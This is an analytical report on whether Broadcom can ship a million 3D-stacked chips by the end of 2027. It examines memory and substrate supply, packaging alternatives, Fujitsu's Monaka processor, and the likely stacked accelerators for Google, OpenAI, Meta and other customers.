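On Broadcom's earnings call of 3 June 2026, the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked whether the company could get extra wafers and HBM when a customer wanted more. Chief executive Hock Tan said Broadcom was "very comfortable" that it had secured supply "of the types you mentioned" for its needs in 2026 and 2027, and was working on 2028 and 2029. Asked again whether suppliers would provide more if customers wanted it, Tan replied "by and large, yes" (Broadcom, *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

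This is the best public evidence that Broadcom has the materials it needs. But the words "wafers and HBM" were Arcuri's, and Tan did not mention SoIC, CoWoS or any stacked product. "Our needs" also refers to Broadcom's whole plan, which the company could meet with fewer stacked packages and more flat ones.

Three months later Tan sounded more cautious. He named difficulties for fiscal 2027 with land, power, data-centre buildings, leading-edge silicon, substrates and memory, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026). He still said Broadcom had enough supply for its higher revenue forecast. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, quotes him as saying "We can ship significantly more", and reports that the outlook also reflected doubts about whether customers could install the chips on time. Broadcom can sell chips to a customer whose data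 centre is unfinished, but that customer may well ask for later delivery.

Memory is harder to assess. Millward writes that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers, although shortages can delay their use of its products. That seems to conflict with Tan's answer in June, which implied that Broadcom had secured HBM. Tan's September remark may have been about the ordinary memory in servers, which customers buy separately. Or some customers may buy their own HBM while others leave it to Broadcom. In June Tan also said that customers made sure HBM and other memory would be available before they placed orders.

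A million packages with six to 12 HBM stacks each would need 6 million to 12 million stacks. KGI reported in March that HBM4 shortages were holding back even Nvidia, and that a redesign at SK hynix, the largest HBM supplier, could delay shipments by about three months. Stacked server processors that use ordinary DDR memory avoid these shortages and may also be able to use smaller interposers.

Substrates are the bottleneck that Broadcom is trying hardest to fix itself. Manufacturers make them on rectangular panels, typically about half a metre on each side. One of Broadcom's designs uses a substrate of 100 by 100 mm. At most 25 of these fit on a panel of that size, so a million would need at least 40,000 panels. Large substrates also warp more easily, and a single defect wastes more material.

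Tan said in September that Broadcom and a partner were building substrate capacity at Broadcom's factory in Singapore, with production to begin in fiscal 2027. The partner is probably Powertech Technology, a Taiwanese packaging company. TrendForce cites a July report that Powertech planned to invest $400 million in a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore to make finer wiring for advanced substrates.

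A plant that opens in late 2026, near the start of fiscal 2027, could help with the million packages, but one that opens in October 2027, near the end of that fiscal year, would hardly matter because customers usually have to test and approve parts from a new factory. Neither Tan's remarks nor the joint-venture report gives the number of substrates the plant will make.

### The Samsung memorandum

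On 25 July 2026 Samsung and Broadcom announced a partnership that could eventually give Broadcom a second source of advanced silicon. Fortune (2026) called it a "contract" worth more than $200 billion, but Samsung's press release (2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding whose value the companies "expect" to exceed $200 billion through 2030. Such memoranda usually record intentions without committing either side to buy or deliver a fixed amount.

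The sum covers both memory and chip manufacturing, and Samsung does not say how it is divided between them. For memory, the companies plan to collaborate on HBM for Broadcom's next AI accelerators. For manufacturing, they will focus on Samsung's processes at 2nm and below, and the only product family Samsung names is Broadcom's wireless communications chips. They also expect to cooperate on 2.3D and 2.5D packaging, but Samsung does not mention 3D stacking. 2.3D packaging usually uses an organic interposer instead of a silicon one.

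The memorandum is unlikely to add many stacked packages by the end of 2027. Broadcom's platform depends on TSMC's bonding process, and a die designed for TSMC's 2nm process would have to be redesigned for Samsung's, because each foundry has its own layout rules and circuit blocks. Redesigning, testing and ramping up production of a large processor normally takes years. HBM could help sooner because Samsung already makes it. Its standard interface lets a processor use memory from different suppliers, although customers still have to approve each supplier.

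### Intel's EMIB-T as an alternative to CoWoS

Intel could relieve the packaging shortage. Its Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge, or EMIB, connects neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate, so the package needs no interposer. CoWoS-L puts its bridges in a separate layer between the dies and the substrate.

EMIB-T is a newer version of EMIB with TSVs through the bridges. In ordinary EMIB, power for circuits above a bridge has to come up beside it and travel sideways, whereas the TSVs carry power straight through. Ahmad and colleagues report that, according to Intel, this reduces voltage loss by 68 to 80%. The bridges also contain capacitors and a power distribution grid, both of which help with the newest HBM.

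Removing the interposer removes one limit on package size. TSMC makes interposers on round wafers, where large rectangular pieces leave wasted space at the edge. Intel builds EMIB-T packages on rectangular panels and has shown a 240 mm by 240 mm test package, an area of about 67 reticles. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in that sample, so it is better evidence of Intel's ambitions than of what customers can order.

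The sizes closer to production are much smaller. Intel has tested connections about 36 µm apart on packages with two reticles' worth of silicon and aims to certify 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. Ahmad and colleagues consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages, but they find it behind in several areas, including built-in capacitors and voltage regulators. TSMC also has years more experience making such packages in volume. Google has nonetheless reportedly chosen EMIB-T for its next TPU, according to Shilov (2026) in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*.

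EMIB-T should be able to carry stacked dies. The bridge connects to the solder bumps under the lower die, and those bumps can be the same whether or not another die sits on top. Intel's Clearwater Forest processor already combines stacks of hybrid-bonded dies with the older version of EMIB. But neither Intel nor Broadcom appears to have shown a stack from TSMC's SoIC lines on EMIB-T.

That combination would raise practical problems. TSMC would have to deliver finished stacks to Intel, which would mount them on another kind of substrate that warps differently. The companies would also have to agree on who pays when an expensive stack fails during assembly. EMIB-T would replace only the CoWoS step, so Broadcom would still need TSMC's wafers and bonding. Designers have to place a die's connections to suit the package, so it is probably too late to move a product due in 2027 from CoWoS to EMIB-T.

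## Fujitsu's Monaka, the first product

Monaka is the only chip on Broadcom's stacking platform whose design is public. Fujitsu designed the 144-core server processor in Japan, with a subsidy from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency. Its cores use the Arm instruction set, also standard in phones. Ryohei Okazaki, lead architect of Fujitsu's processor team, presented the design on 24 August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design.

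### Four stacks and an input/output die

Each package contains nine dies. A diagram from Fujitsu (2025) shows four two-die stacks and one input/output (I/O) die on a silicon interposer. The upper die of each stack has 36 cores, according to AleksandarK's *Fujitsu Previews Monaka*, and the lower one holds cache. The I/O die connects the package, which has no HBM, to 12 channels of DDR5 memory and to PCIe 6.0 devices.

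Monaka's core dies use TSMC's N2P process and the other five dies use N5, according to ServeTheHome's *Fujitsu’s Arm-based Monaka Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Less than 30% of the silicon is 2nm.

That percentage gives a rough limit on the size of the core dies, which Fujitsu does not appear to have published. Suppose that each core die has the same area, *a*, as the cache die under it, and that the I/O die is no larger than the reticle limit of 858 mm². Then:

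4*a* < 0.3 × (8*a* + 858), so *a* < 161 mm²

If the cache dies are larger than the core dies, the core dies could be larger too. But this estimate makes the core dies much smaller than the 400 mm² dies in the earlier wafer calculation. At 0.1 defects per cm², about 85% of the core dies would work, giving about 330 good ones per wafer. Half a million Monakas would need about 6,000 wafers at 2nm, or 6% of one month's output at 100,000 wafers a month.

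### Moving the cache under the cores

A processor's last-level cache is the final on-chip store that a core checks before it fetches data from main memory, which takes much longer. Monaka's last-level cache is entirely on the lower dies. In AMD's stacked processors, by contrast, the compute dies have their own last-level cache, and the extra die only enlarges it. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) instead compares Monaka with Intel's Clearwater Forest, which also places its cores above a base containing cache.

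Putting the cache on its own die leaves more of the expensive 2nm silicon for cores. Fujitsu does not appear to have disclosed the cache's capacity, so the increase over a flat design can't be calculated.

The drawback is that every access to the last-level cache has to leave the core die. For data in the same stack, the delay should be small, because the dies are only micrometres apart, while a signal may travel several millimetres sideways within one of them. Stacking can even shorten the sideways trip, since a flat die with the same circuits would have twice the area and sides about 40% longer. Fujitsu (2024) listed low latency as an advantage of the design, and Intel's stacked test chip had lower latency than its flat equivalent, but Fujitsu has not published a latency measurement for Monaka.

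Data in another stack takes much longer to reach. A request goes down into the cache die, across the interposer to the I/O die, and across the interposer again to the second stack, and then the data has to come back. At Hot Chips, the analyst Ian Cutress asked whether Fujitsu was doing anything special to reduce the delay between cores on opposite sides of the package. Fujitsu cited the face-to-face bonding but declined to give latency figures, according to Tom's Hardware. That was only a partial answer, because the bonding doesn't shorten the route through the I/O die.

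This longer delay comes from dividing the cores among four stacks, and would exist even if each stack were a single flat die. Chips and Cheese's *Fujitsu's Monaka CPU* notes that Monaka resembles AMD's EPYC server processors, which also arrange their compute dies around a central I/O die.

Software can avoid many of the long trips. Monaka can appear to the operating system as one region of 144 cores, four regions of 36 or eight of 18. With four regions, each has as many cores as a stack, so a program that keeps its work and data within one region should rarely need another stack's cache. The single region suits programs that need a lot of memory.

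### Clock speed and power

Press reports give Monaka's clock speed as 2.1, 2.9 or 3.8 GHz, and all three are right. Fujitsu is making two versions, with base clocks of 2.1 and 2.9 GHz, the speeds they should sustain under a heavy load. The maximum is 3.8 GHz, according to ServerNews' *144-ядерные Arm-процессоры Fujitsu MONAKA станут доступны в ноябре* (2026), which reports Fujitsu's sales announcement. The arithmetic rates below come from Digital Citizen's *Fujitsu Monaka CPU Combines 144 Arm Cores With 3D Stacked SRAM*.

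| | High-efficiency version | High-performance version |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 350 W | 500 W |
| Cooling | Air | Liquid |
| Base clock | 2.1 GHz | 2.9 GHz |
| 64-bit matrix arithmetic, operations a second | 4.36 trillion | 6.01 trillion |
| 8-bit arithmetic, operations a second | 69.7 trillion | 96.2 trillion |

These rates are probably calculated, not measured. Each core has two vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. A unit is 256 bits wide, so it can process four 64-bit numbers per clock cycle, and multiplying and adding counts as two operations. At 2.9 GHz, the theoretical maximum is therefore:

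144 cores × 2 units × 4 numbers × 2 operations × 2.9 billion cycles = 6.68 trillion operations a second

The figure in the table is 90% of that, and the slower version's figure is also 90% of its maximum. Real measurements would be unlikely to match so closely. On these numbers, the high-performance version does 38% more work and uses 43% more power.

Fujitsu saves power mainly by running the chip at a voltage about 30% below that of similar designs. The power that transistors use for switching is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 30% cut roughly halves it at the same clock speed (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Fujitsu has not disclosed the actual voltage.

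At low voltage, small fluctuations in the power supply matter more. Fujitsu placed voltage regulators on the cache die, directly beneath the cores' floating-point units, so that each core's voltage and clock speed can change separately. The regulators are analogue circuits, which gain little from a 2nm process. Their disadvantage is that they turn excess voltage into heat in the die farther from the cooler.

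Fujitsu evidently considers that heat manageable. It specifies air cooling in rooms at up to 40°C for its slimmest server, which is 1U (about 4.4 cm) high and uses the 2.1 GHz version. The 2.9 GHz version can use cooling water at up to 45°C. These are a supplier's specifications, but they suggest that a stack with cores above cache doesn't need exotic cooling.

### AI work without a dedicated AI unit

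Monaka is a general-purpose processor that runs AI on its vector units. Fujitsu advertises it for AI as well as databases and other ordinary server work. Peddie (2026), in *Fujitsu Monaka exports AI chips globally*, confirms that Monaka has no neural processing unit (NPU), a block of circuits dedicated to AI calculations.

Its vector units are narrower than the 512-bit units of its predecessor, A64FX, which had HBM and powered Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Okazaki explained that Fujitsu designed Monaka for data centres and wanted to keep each core small. However, Monaka has special instructions for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. They probably account for its 8-bit rate, which is about twice what ordinary vector instructions could achieve on the same units.

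Memory bandwidth often limits language models more than arithmetic does. Monaka supports DDR5-8800, which transfers 8 bytes per channel 8.8 billion times a second. Its twelve channels supply 845 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the 819 gigabytes a second from one HBM3 stack. Broadcom's lead AI design has six of these stacks.

In Fujitsu's own tests, its platform produced 55.2 tokens (words or parts of words) a second with Gemma4-31B and 307 with gpt-oss-20B, according to Business Quarter's *Fujitsu expands European enterprise AI infrastructure options* (2026). The platform handled two requests at a time in both tests. If the first figure counts both requests together, the processor made 27.6 passes through Gemma's 31 billion parameters each second. At one byte per parameter, that requires reading 856 gigabytes a second from memory, slightly more than one Monaka can supply, so Fujitsu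 probably used two processors or compressed the model further. gpt-oss-20B is much faster because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

Those speeds are good enough for a chatbot with a few users. Fujitsu recommends the processor for small and medium-sized models and offers servers with GPUs for larger ones. Monaka is a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose processor, and Fujitsu claims it has twice the AI throughput of other CPUs. The size of that advantage depends on which CPUs Fujitsu chose for the comparison.

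The dedicated AI unit is due in 2029 with the next generation, Monaka-X, too late to count towards Broadcom's million. Fujitsu plans to make Monaka-X on a 1.4nm process and give it NVLink Fusion, a fast connection to Nvidia's GPUs. The chip will also go into Japan's next flagship supercomputer. Tom's Hardware reports a plan for the Japanese foundry Rapidus to make a 1.4nm NPU, which Fujitsu would put in the same package as its CPU. This NPU is probably the AI unit intended for Monaka-X.

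### From samples to sales

Broadcom had promised production shipments from February 2026. It announced that month that it was shipping chips, but these were probably the engineering samples that Cherney described. In August, Fujitsu was still offering evaluation samples and expected volume production in 2027.

Broadcom therefore started shipping by its date, but not in production quantities. Fujitsu's own schedule seems to have held, since its 2025 slides already listed general availability in 2027. On 12 February 2026, two weeks before Broadcom's announcement, Fujitsu (2026) said it would start producing Monaka servers by the end of its fiscal year, 31 March 2027. Monaka's timing is a reason to treat Broadcom's other shipping dates cautiously, because what Broadcom calls "shipping" can begin more than a year before customers receive finished products in volume.

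Fujitsu (2026) announced the start of global sales on 14 September. According to ServerNews, Fujitsu planned to let customers in Japan and Europe order servers from November, with volume shipments from April 2027. Peddie expected the processor itself to ship in November, which could mean early deliveries to other server makers such as Supermicro, an American company that has a supply deal with Fujitsu.

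Sales have opened at least partly on schedule. On 30 November, Business Quarter reported that European customers could order from December, a month later than Fujitsu had planned, with shipments still due to start in April. Japanese orders probably opened in November, given Fujitsu's comments that month on early demand, but this does not appear to have been publicly confirmed.

Those comments came from its chief technology officer, Vivek Mahajan, in a Bloomberg interview on 24 November. Mahajan said that initial demand was higher than Fujitsu had expected and that interest was growing in Japan, the United States and Europe, according to IT之家's *富士通CTO：FUJITSU-MONAKA服务器CPU初期需求旺盛，超出企业预期* (2026). Fujitsu had contacted TSMC and other suppliers to make sure that supply could keep up. DIGITIMES's *富士通Monaka伺服器晶片初期需求超預期 2奈米Arm晶片直攻英特爾、超微* (2026) attributes the demand mainly to customers looking for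 alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers. (Monaka is only a partial alternative, since it depends on Broadcom's stacking platform and on TSMC's factories.)

Neither account of the interview includes an order figure, and much of the publicly known interest is still at the trial stage. Fujitsu (2025) announced that the French cloud company Scaleway had signed a memorandum in November 2025 to evaluate Monaka for AI. A year later, Fujitsu (2026) announced trials in Singapore. Contacting TSMC about supply is a stronger sign of demand, because a company would have little reason to do that if it expected to sell only the chips it had already ordered.

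### How much of the million Monaka could supply

IT之家 gives three sales targets that Fujitsu set before the interview:

- ¥35 billion of sales in the first fiscal year, a little over $200 million
- 500,000 chips shipped within two years
- ¥500 billion of sales a year by 2035

The first two targets imply that most of the chips will ship in the second year. If Fujitsu sold 250,000 chips each year, first-year sales of ¥35 billion would mean a price of ¥140,000 per chip, or less than $1,000, which is implausibly low for a 144-core server processor. At an assumed price of ¥500,000, Fujitsu would sell 70,000 chips in the first year and need to sell 430,000 in the second to reach its target.

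The first fiscal year is most likely the one from April 2027 to March 2028, since volume shipments start in April. If Broadcom sells its packages to Fujitsu about three months before Fujitsu sells them on, Broadcom would have sold the whole first year's supply by the end of December 2027. The table shows how many chips that supply would add to the million, counting each package as one chip.

| Basis for the estimate | Monakas sold by Broadcom by the end of 2027 | Share of the million |
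|---|---|---|
| First-year sales at ¥1,000,000 a chip | 35,000 | 3.5% |
| First-year sales at ¥500,000 a chip | 70,000 | 7% |
| First-year sales at ¥250,000 a chip | 140,000 | 14% |
| Half of the two-year target | 250,000 | 25% |
| All of the two-year target | 500,000 | 50% |

The last row would require Fujitsu to be about a year ahead of the schedule assumed here. It could apply if the "first fiscal year" is the one ending in March 2027, but ¥35 billion of sales before volume shipments begin is hard to believe. The first three rows would be too high if the ¥35 billion includes whole servers, because processors would be only part of that total.

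A reasonable estimate is 50,000 to 150,000 Monakas, or 5 to 15% of the million. The upper half of that range allows for the strong demand Mahajan described. The number of wafers needed should not prevent Fujitsu from meeting that demand, since an extra 100,000 Monakas would take only about 1,200 wafers at 2nm, based on the die size estimated above. But Fujitsu is a small customer competing for scarce 2nm capacity, and production of any extra wafers would have to start by about mid-2027.

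Monaka's share of the million would be much larger if Bharadwaj was counting bonded pairs of dies instead of packages, because each Monaka contains four pairs. In that case, 150,000 Monakas would account for 600,000 of the million, and 250,000 would account for all of it. But "chip" seems more likely to mean a package. If so, other customers' products probably have to supply 850,000 units or more, and at least 500,000 even if Fujitsu reaches its two-year target by the end of 2027.

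## Which other chips could make up the million

Fujitsu is the only customer Broadcom has named for a stacked chip. Broadcom has not identified the other five stacked products that Cherney reported. The two due to ship in late 2026 matter most, because they and Monaka have to supply most of the million. The best clues to their identity are the timing and size of each customer's orders and the little that the companies have disclosed about packaging.

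### From adopting the platform to shipping a chip

Broadcom had very few custom AI customers to begin with, so the change from "a majority" of customers in its 2024 announcement to "pretty much all" in February 2026 does not necessarily mean rapid growth. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company still counted only three such customers in September 2025, plus four prospects. If it had the same three in December 2024, "a majority" could mean two companies.

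By June 2026 Broadcom had six customers: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two that it has not named. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, so the six probably have about five families of chips. Cherney's list also has five stacked products besides Monaka, and "pretty much all" would be literally true if each family had one. But Broadcom could equally have two stacked products for one customer and none for another. Tom's Hardware wrote in December 2024 that Broadcom would use the platform for companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI, but did not link it to any of their specific chips.

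Customers also adopt the platform long before their chips ship. Fujitsu had publicly adopted it by December 2024 and expects volume shipments from April 2027, 28 months later. At that pace, a customer would need to have adopted it by August 2025 to get volume shipments by the end of 2027. Some customers will be faster, but one that started in February 2026 would add very few chips to the million.

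### Which chips fit the dates

Fujitsu was the platform's first customer, and the next two stacked products were not due until the second half of 2026. That rules out accelerators already in production in early 2026, such as Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, which Anthropic was using by December 2025.

MTIA 300, a chip in Meta's Training and Inference Accelerator family, is almost certainly another. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* reported that it was already in production when Meta announced its new chips, before mid-April 2026. Stacking would also benefit this chip less than most. Meta (2026) explains that the recommendation models it trains on MTIA 300 depend mainly on fast communication between hundreds of accelerators, which stacking does little to improve.

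Several chips do fit the dates. On the September earnings call, Tan went through Broadcom's current and planned shipments, which Broadcom's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records in full. Together with what Tan said in June about the unnamed customers, the candidates are:

- Google's TPU 8i, which entered production shipment in the quarter that ended in early August
- OpenAI's Jalapeño, which Broadcom also shipped in that quarter
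- an MTIA accelerator for Meta, with production shipments expected by early November
- the chips of the two unnamed customers, with shipments expected to begin in late 2026

So at least five chips could fill two places, and timing alone cannot separate them.

### What each customer has ordered

Broadcom discusses large orders in gigawatts (GW) of data-centre power. The table combines the figures Tan gave in June and September, some of which are firmer than others. OpenAI's 1.3 GW is a contractual commitment, while Tan described the 2028 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI as capacity for which Broadcom had "line of sight".

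| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW of Ironwood | 5 GW of TPU 8i | 10 GW more |
| OpenAI | First shipments, no figure | 1.3 GW of Jalapeño | Over 5 GW of Jalapeño and its successor |
| Meta | First shipments, no figure | Deliveries begin on a 1 GW order | 3 GW in total by the end of the year |
| Google, for its own use | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Two unnamed customers | First shipments, no figure | No figure | No figure |

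If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts (kW) of data-centre power, one gigawatt supports 500,000 accelerators. Meta's MTIA 450, for example, is rated at 1.4 kW, which would leave 0.6 kW for its share of cooling, networking and other equipment. A gigawatt would support more accelerators if each used less power.

On that assumption, Anthropic's 5 GW would take 2.5 million TPUs, OpenAI's 1.3 GW would take 650,000 Jalapeños, and Meta's first gigawatt would take 500,000 MTIA chips. Tan warned that unfinished data centres could delay some deployments, so Broadcom may not deliver all these chips by the end of 2027. But the numbers are large enough that one major customer could account for most of the million, if its chip is stacked.

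### Google and Anthropic

TPU 8i is an accelerator for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Tan said it has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood and performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Another version, 8t, would not count towards Broadcom's million because Google is developing it with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek.

The main reason to doubt that TPU 8i is stacked is its volume. Even if Broadcom delivered only half of Anthropic's 5 GW by the end of 2027, that would be about 1.25 million chips, before counting any Google keeps. If those chips were stacked, a forecast of "at least" one million stacked chips across all designs would be strangely low. Bharadwaj gave the forecast in February, before Broadcom signed the 5 GW agreement with Anthropic in April, so he may not have included that demand. But TPUs were already Broadcom's best-selling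 custom chips, and it would have expected to sell many of the next generation.

Tan didn't mention stacking when he used TPU 8i as an example of how hard these accelerators are to develop. That omission is much weaker evidence, because he didn't mention 3D stacking anywhere on the September call, even for Monaka.

It is harder to tell whether Google's next TPU will be stacked. Google has reportedly chosen EMIB-T packaging, which should work with either flat or stacked dies. Tan described future TPUs only as "increasingly complex" and connected them with demand in 2028 and 2029. If one of them is stacked, it could be among the three products due for sampling in 2027, but it would come too late to contribute much to the million.

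Anthropic does not add another candidate chip, because the chips it receives are TPUs. If Google used stacking in a TPU that Anthropic also bought, Broadcom could count both companies as adopters of the platform even though they used the same design.

### OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, its first accelerator, on 24 June. Like TPU 8i, it is for inference. Engineering samples were already running AI models in the lab at the intended speed and power, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of the year.

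Photographs of Jalapeño appear to show one very large compute die, which would make it an exception among large accelerators. However, a photograph taken from above can't show whether the chip is stacked, because the upper die of a face-to-face stack has its bare back to the camera and can completely hide the die below. The photographs are better evidence against several stacks side by side than against a single stack.

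The short development time is stronger evidence that OpenAI's chip is flat. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to go from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest anyone has done so for a high-performance chip. Stacking makes layout, cooling and power delivery harder. A stacked chip may still be possible in nine months, but a company designing its first chip on that schedule had good reason to avoid a new kind of packaging.

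OpenAI also credits Broadcom with turning the design into silicon and with networking, but does not mention 3D packaging. Both companies would have had reason to advertise it, especially Broadcom, which was looking for ways to promote the platform.

Nothing OpenAI has published about its chip requires a second layer, but the company's goals are the best argument that the chip has one. OpenAI wants the throughput of leading accelerators with "latency closer to the fastest specialized inference systems". Some of those systems are fast because they keep much of a model in SRAM, and a lower die full of SRAM would provide more of it. OpenAI also says the design reduces data movement, but a flat chip can pursue low latency and less data movement too.

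Jalapeño is therefore probably flat. This matters for the forecast because its order is large enough to fill most of the gap. If the chip were stacked, 650,000 Jalapeños and 100,000 Monakas would make 750,000, and the other stacked product due in late 2026 would need to supply only the remaining 250,000.

Its successor is a better candidate for stacking. Tan said in September that it was approaching tape-out, so samples could arrive in 2027, when samples of three of Broadcom's stacked products should also arrive. OpenAI and Broadcom are also developing a third generation. In June, Tan told analysts that the price of XPUs would rise because future chips would include fast SRAM and processor cores and become "basically multi die with lots of HBM" (Broadcom). That description fits both a 3.5D package and a 2.5D package with more dies.

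Even if Jalapeño's successor is stacked, it would add little to the one million chips forecast by 2027. Tan expects OpenAI to deploy the successor in 2028 and assigned all of the 2027 capacity to Jalapeño.

### Meta

Meta has disclosed much more about its chips. The MTIA family runs from MTIA 100 to MTIA 500, and Meta announced the four newest members together, with a new one due about every six months. Wccftech's *Meta & Broadcom Announce Development of Custom AI Silicon* lists their specifications:

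| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 800 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,700 W |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384 to 512 GB |
| HBM bandwidth, per second | 6.1 TB | 9.2 TB | 18.4 TB | 27.6 TB |
| 8-bit arithmetic, operations a second | 1.2 quadrillion | 6 quadrillion | 7 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion |

These chips consist of chiplets, small dies designed to be combined in one package. Chiplets can sit side by side or on top of each other, so using them is not evidence of stacking. The performance figures do not require stacking either. Peddie, in *Meta’s AI chips epitomize hybrid hyperscalers*, reports a 25-fold increase in computing speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, but that figure appears to compare 4-bit arithmetic on the newer chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the older one. At 8 bits the increase is about eightfold, and most of it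 comes with MTIA 400. From MTIA 400 to MTIA 500, speed rises by two-thirds and power by about 40%, which a newer manufacturing process and somewhat more silicon laid flat could achieve.

MTIA 450's memory is only weak evidence that the chip is 3D stacked. Its 288 gigabytes would fit in eight HBM stacks of 36 gigabytes each. That would give each stack a bandwidth of 2.3 terabytes a second, so they are probably a fast version of HBM4. One of the designs Broadcom presented in December 2024 also had eight stacks of HBM4, along with two 3D stacks. But 288 gigabytes is a common amount of memory for a large accelerator, and Nvidia's Rubin has the same.

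#### The 2nm accelerator

In April 2026 Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership to cover several generations of MTIA, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Broadcom says MTIA will be the industry's first 2nm AI compute accelerator, according to Business Today's *Meta strikes AI chip deal with Broadcom* (2026). In February 2026 Broadcom had called Monaka the industry's first 2nm custom compute SoC on its stacking platform. Both claims can be true, because Monaka is a general-purpose processor.

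A 2nm accelerator is a good candidate for stacking, since Broadcom promotes its 3.5D XDSiP platform as a way to reserve the newest process for the circuits that benefit most. But a flat chip can also use 2nm silicon. Meta says Broadcom will help with "advanced packaging", a term that normally includes flat dies on an interposer. It also says the partnership builds on Broadcom's "XPU platform", which is a broader name than 3.5D XDSiP.

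Neither company appears to have said which MTIA chip will be the first on 2nm. MTIA 500 seems the most likely of those announced. It does about 18% more 8-bit arithmetic per watt than MTIA 400 and 450, which are equal on this measure, and one might expect such a gain from a newer process. The comparison is rough because the power figures also include memory. The 2nm chip could also be a later one that Meta has not yet described.

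Tan said in September that Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027. These are most likely MTIA 400, 450 and 500, since MTIA 300 was already in production, and the shipments expected by early November are probably MTIA 400. MTIA 400 is therefore the most likely Meta chip to be one of the two stacked products due in late 2026, although the evidence that it is stacked is no better than for the others.

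The 1 GW order that Tan announced in June is separate from those first shipments, because its deliveries start in the second half of 2027. If the order is for MTIA 500, which would need about 2.3 kW per chip with the same allowance for other equipment, it would come to about 430,000 chips. Half of them might arrive by the end of 2027. So even if MTIA 500 is stacked and on schedule, the order would probably add at most about 220,000 chips to the million.

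Meta can use chips in such quantities. StorageReview reports that Meta has already deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA devices, though most of these must be earlier generations.

#### Iris and Olympus

Another possible candidate is Iris, a reported Meta MTIA chip that IEEE ComSoc (2026), the communications society of the engineering association IEEE, discussed in July. IEEE ComSoc's outline of the MTIA family includes a "v4" for 2027, which the society expects to have advanced packaging and faster memory. The outline is a poor basis for identifying a stacked chip because its numbering differs from Meta's, and because IEEE ComSoc wrote that TSMC will "likely" make MTIA chips at 5nm or 3nm, even though Broadcom had announced a 2nm accelerator three months earlier.

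The other is Olympus, which Meta cancelled. It was to use graphics-style processor designs from Rivos, a chip company Meta had bought. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta dropped it because the system and package were too ambitious and the software was far from ready. It does not say whether Olympus had stacked dies or any connection with Broadcom. But the cancellation shows that a customer can spend heavily on a chip with an advanced package and never put it into production. If one of Broadcom's two stacked products for late 2026 were also cancelled, the forecast would be very hard to reach.

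### The two unnamed customers

The remaining candidates are chips for customers Broadcom has not named. In December 2025 Tan announced a $1 billion order from one such customer, for delivery in late 2026. This customer is probably one of the two unnamed customers Tan described in June, who had by then ordered $6 billion of products between them. Tan expected shipments to them to begin in late 2026 and accelerate in 2027.

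That schedule closely matches the one Broadcom gave in February for its next stacked products, and there are two customers and two products. But Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's new chips began shipping at about the same time, and the unnamed customers look like a good fit partly because too little is known about them to provide evidence against it.

Their orders also look too small. Tan said in September that Broadcom earns $20 billion to $30 billion for each gigawatt. At that rate, $6 billion pays for 0.2 to 0.3 GW, or 100,000 to 150,000 chips at 2 kW each. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, calculated a lower rate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt from Broadcom's forecasts, which would raise the number of chips to about 260,000. Tan also said that four of the six customers would be "huge", which presumably leaves out these two.

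If both stacked products due in late 2026 are for the unnamed customers, they would account for 100,000 to 260,000 packages. Monaka would add perhaps 50,000 to 150,000, for a total of 150,000 to 410,000. To reach a million, the customers would have to order far more than they had by June, or their chips would have to use much less power than 2 kW and cost correspondingly less. More likely, at least one of the stacked products is for a larger customer.

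The total would be higher if Bharadwaj was counting bonded pairs of dies. Each Monaka has four pairs, and if the unnamed customers' chips have two each, the same packages would contain between 400,000 and about 1.1 million pairs. Broadcom could then reach its forecast without orders from Google, OpenAI or Meta, but only near the top of that range.

### The lead design from 2024

In December 2024, Broadcom reported that its lead stacked accelerator, a design with six HBM stacks, had worked on the first attempt. That chip cannot be Monaka, which has no HBM. Yet 14 months later Monaka became the first stacked product to ship, and Broadcom does not seem to have said what happened to the lead design.

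A customer would not normally leave a working accelerator unused for two years. The design may have been a test chip, or the customer may have cancelled it or asked for a newer version. Its memory is out of date, since six HBM3 stacks at the standard rate supply about 4.9 terabytes a second, less than MTIA 300 and about half as much as MTIA 400. If the design is one of the two products due in late 2026, Broadcom has probably given it faster memory.

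### What had shipped by December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Broadcom does not appear to have announced shipping any stacked product besides Monaka. Its results for the quarter that ended on 1 November are due on 9 December, but they may not show whether it has shipped others, since Tan usually describes chips by customer and performance without saying how Broadcom packages them.

The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence of a delay. The second half of the year is not over, and Broadcom often ships custom chips without naming the buyer. Anthropic, for example, had placed a $10 billion order before Tan named it as the customer. Broadcom may already be shipping one or both of the stacked products.

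A bigger risk to the forecast is that the two products due in late 2026 may ship first as samples, as Monaka did. If they also take about a year to reach volume production, customers will receive large numbers only from late 2027. TPU 8i, Jalapeño and the MTIA chip expected in the autumn are further along, since Tan spoke of production shipments or large deployments for all three. Broadcom can therefore reach a million much more easily if one of those three is stacked.

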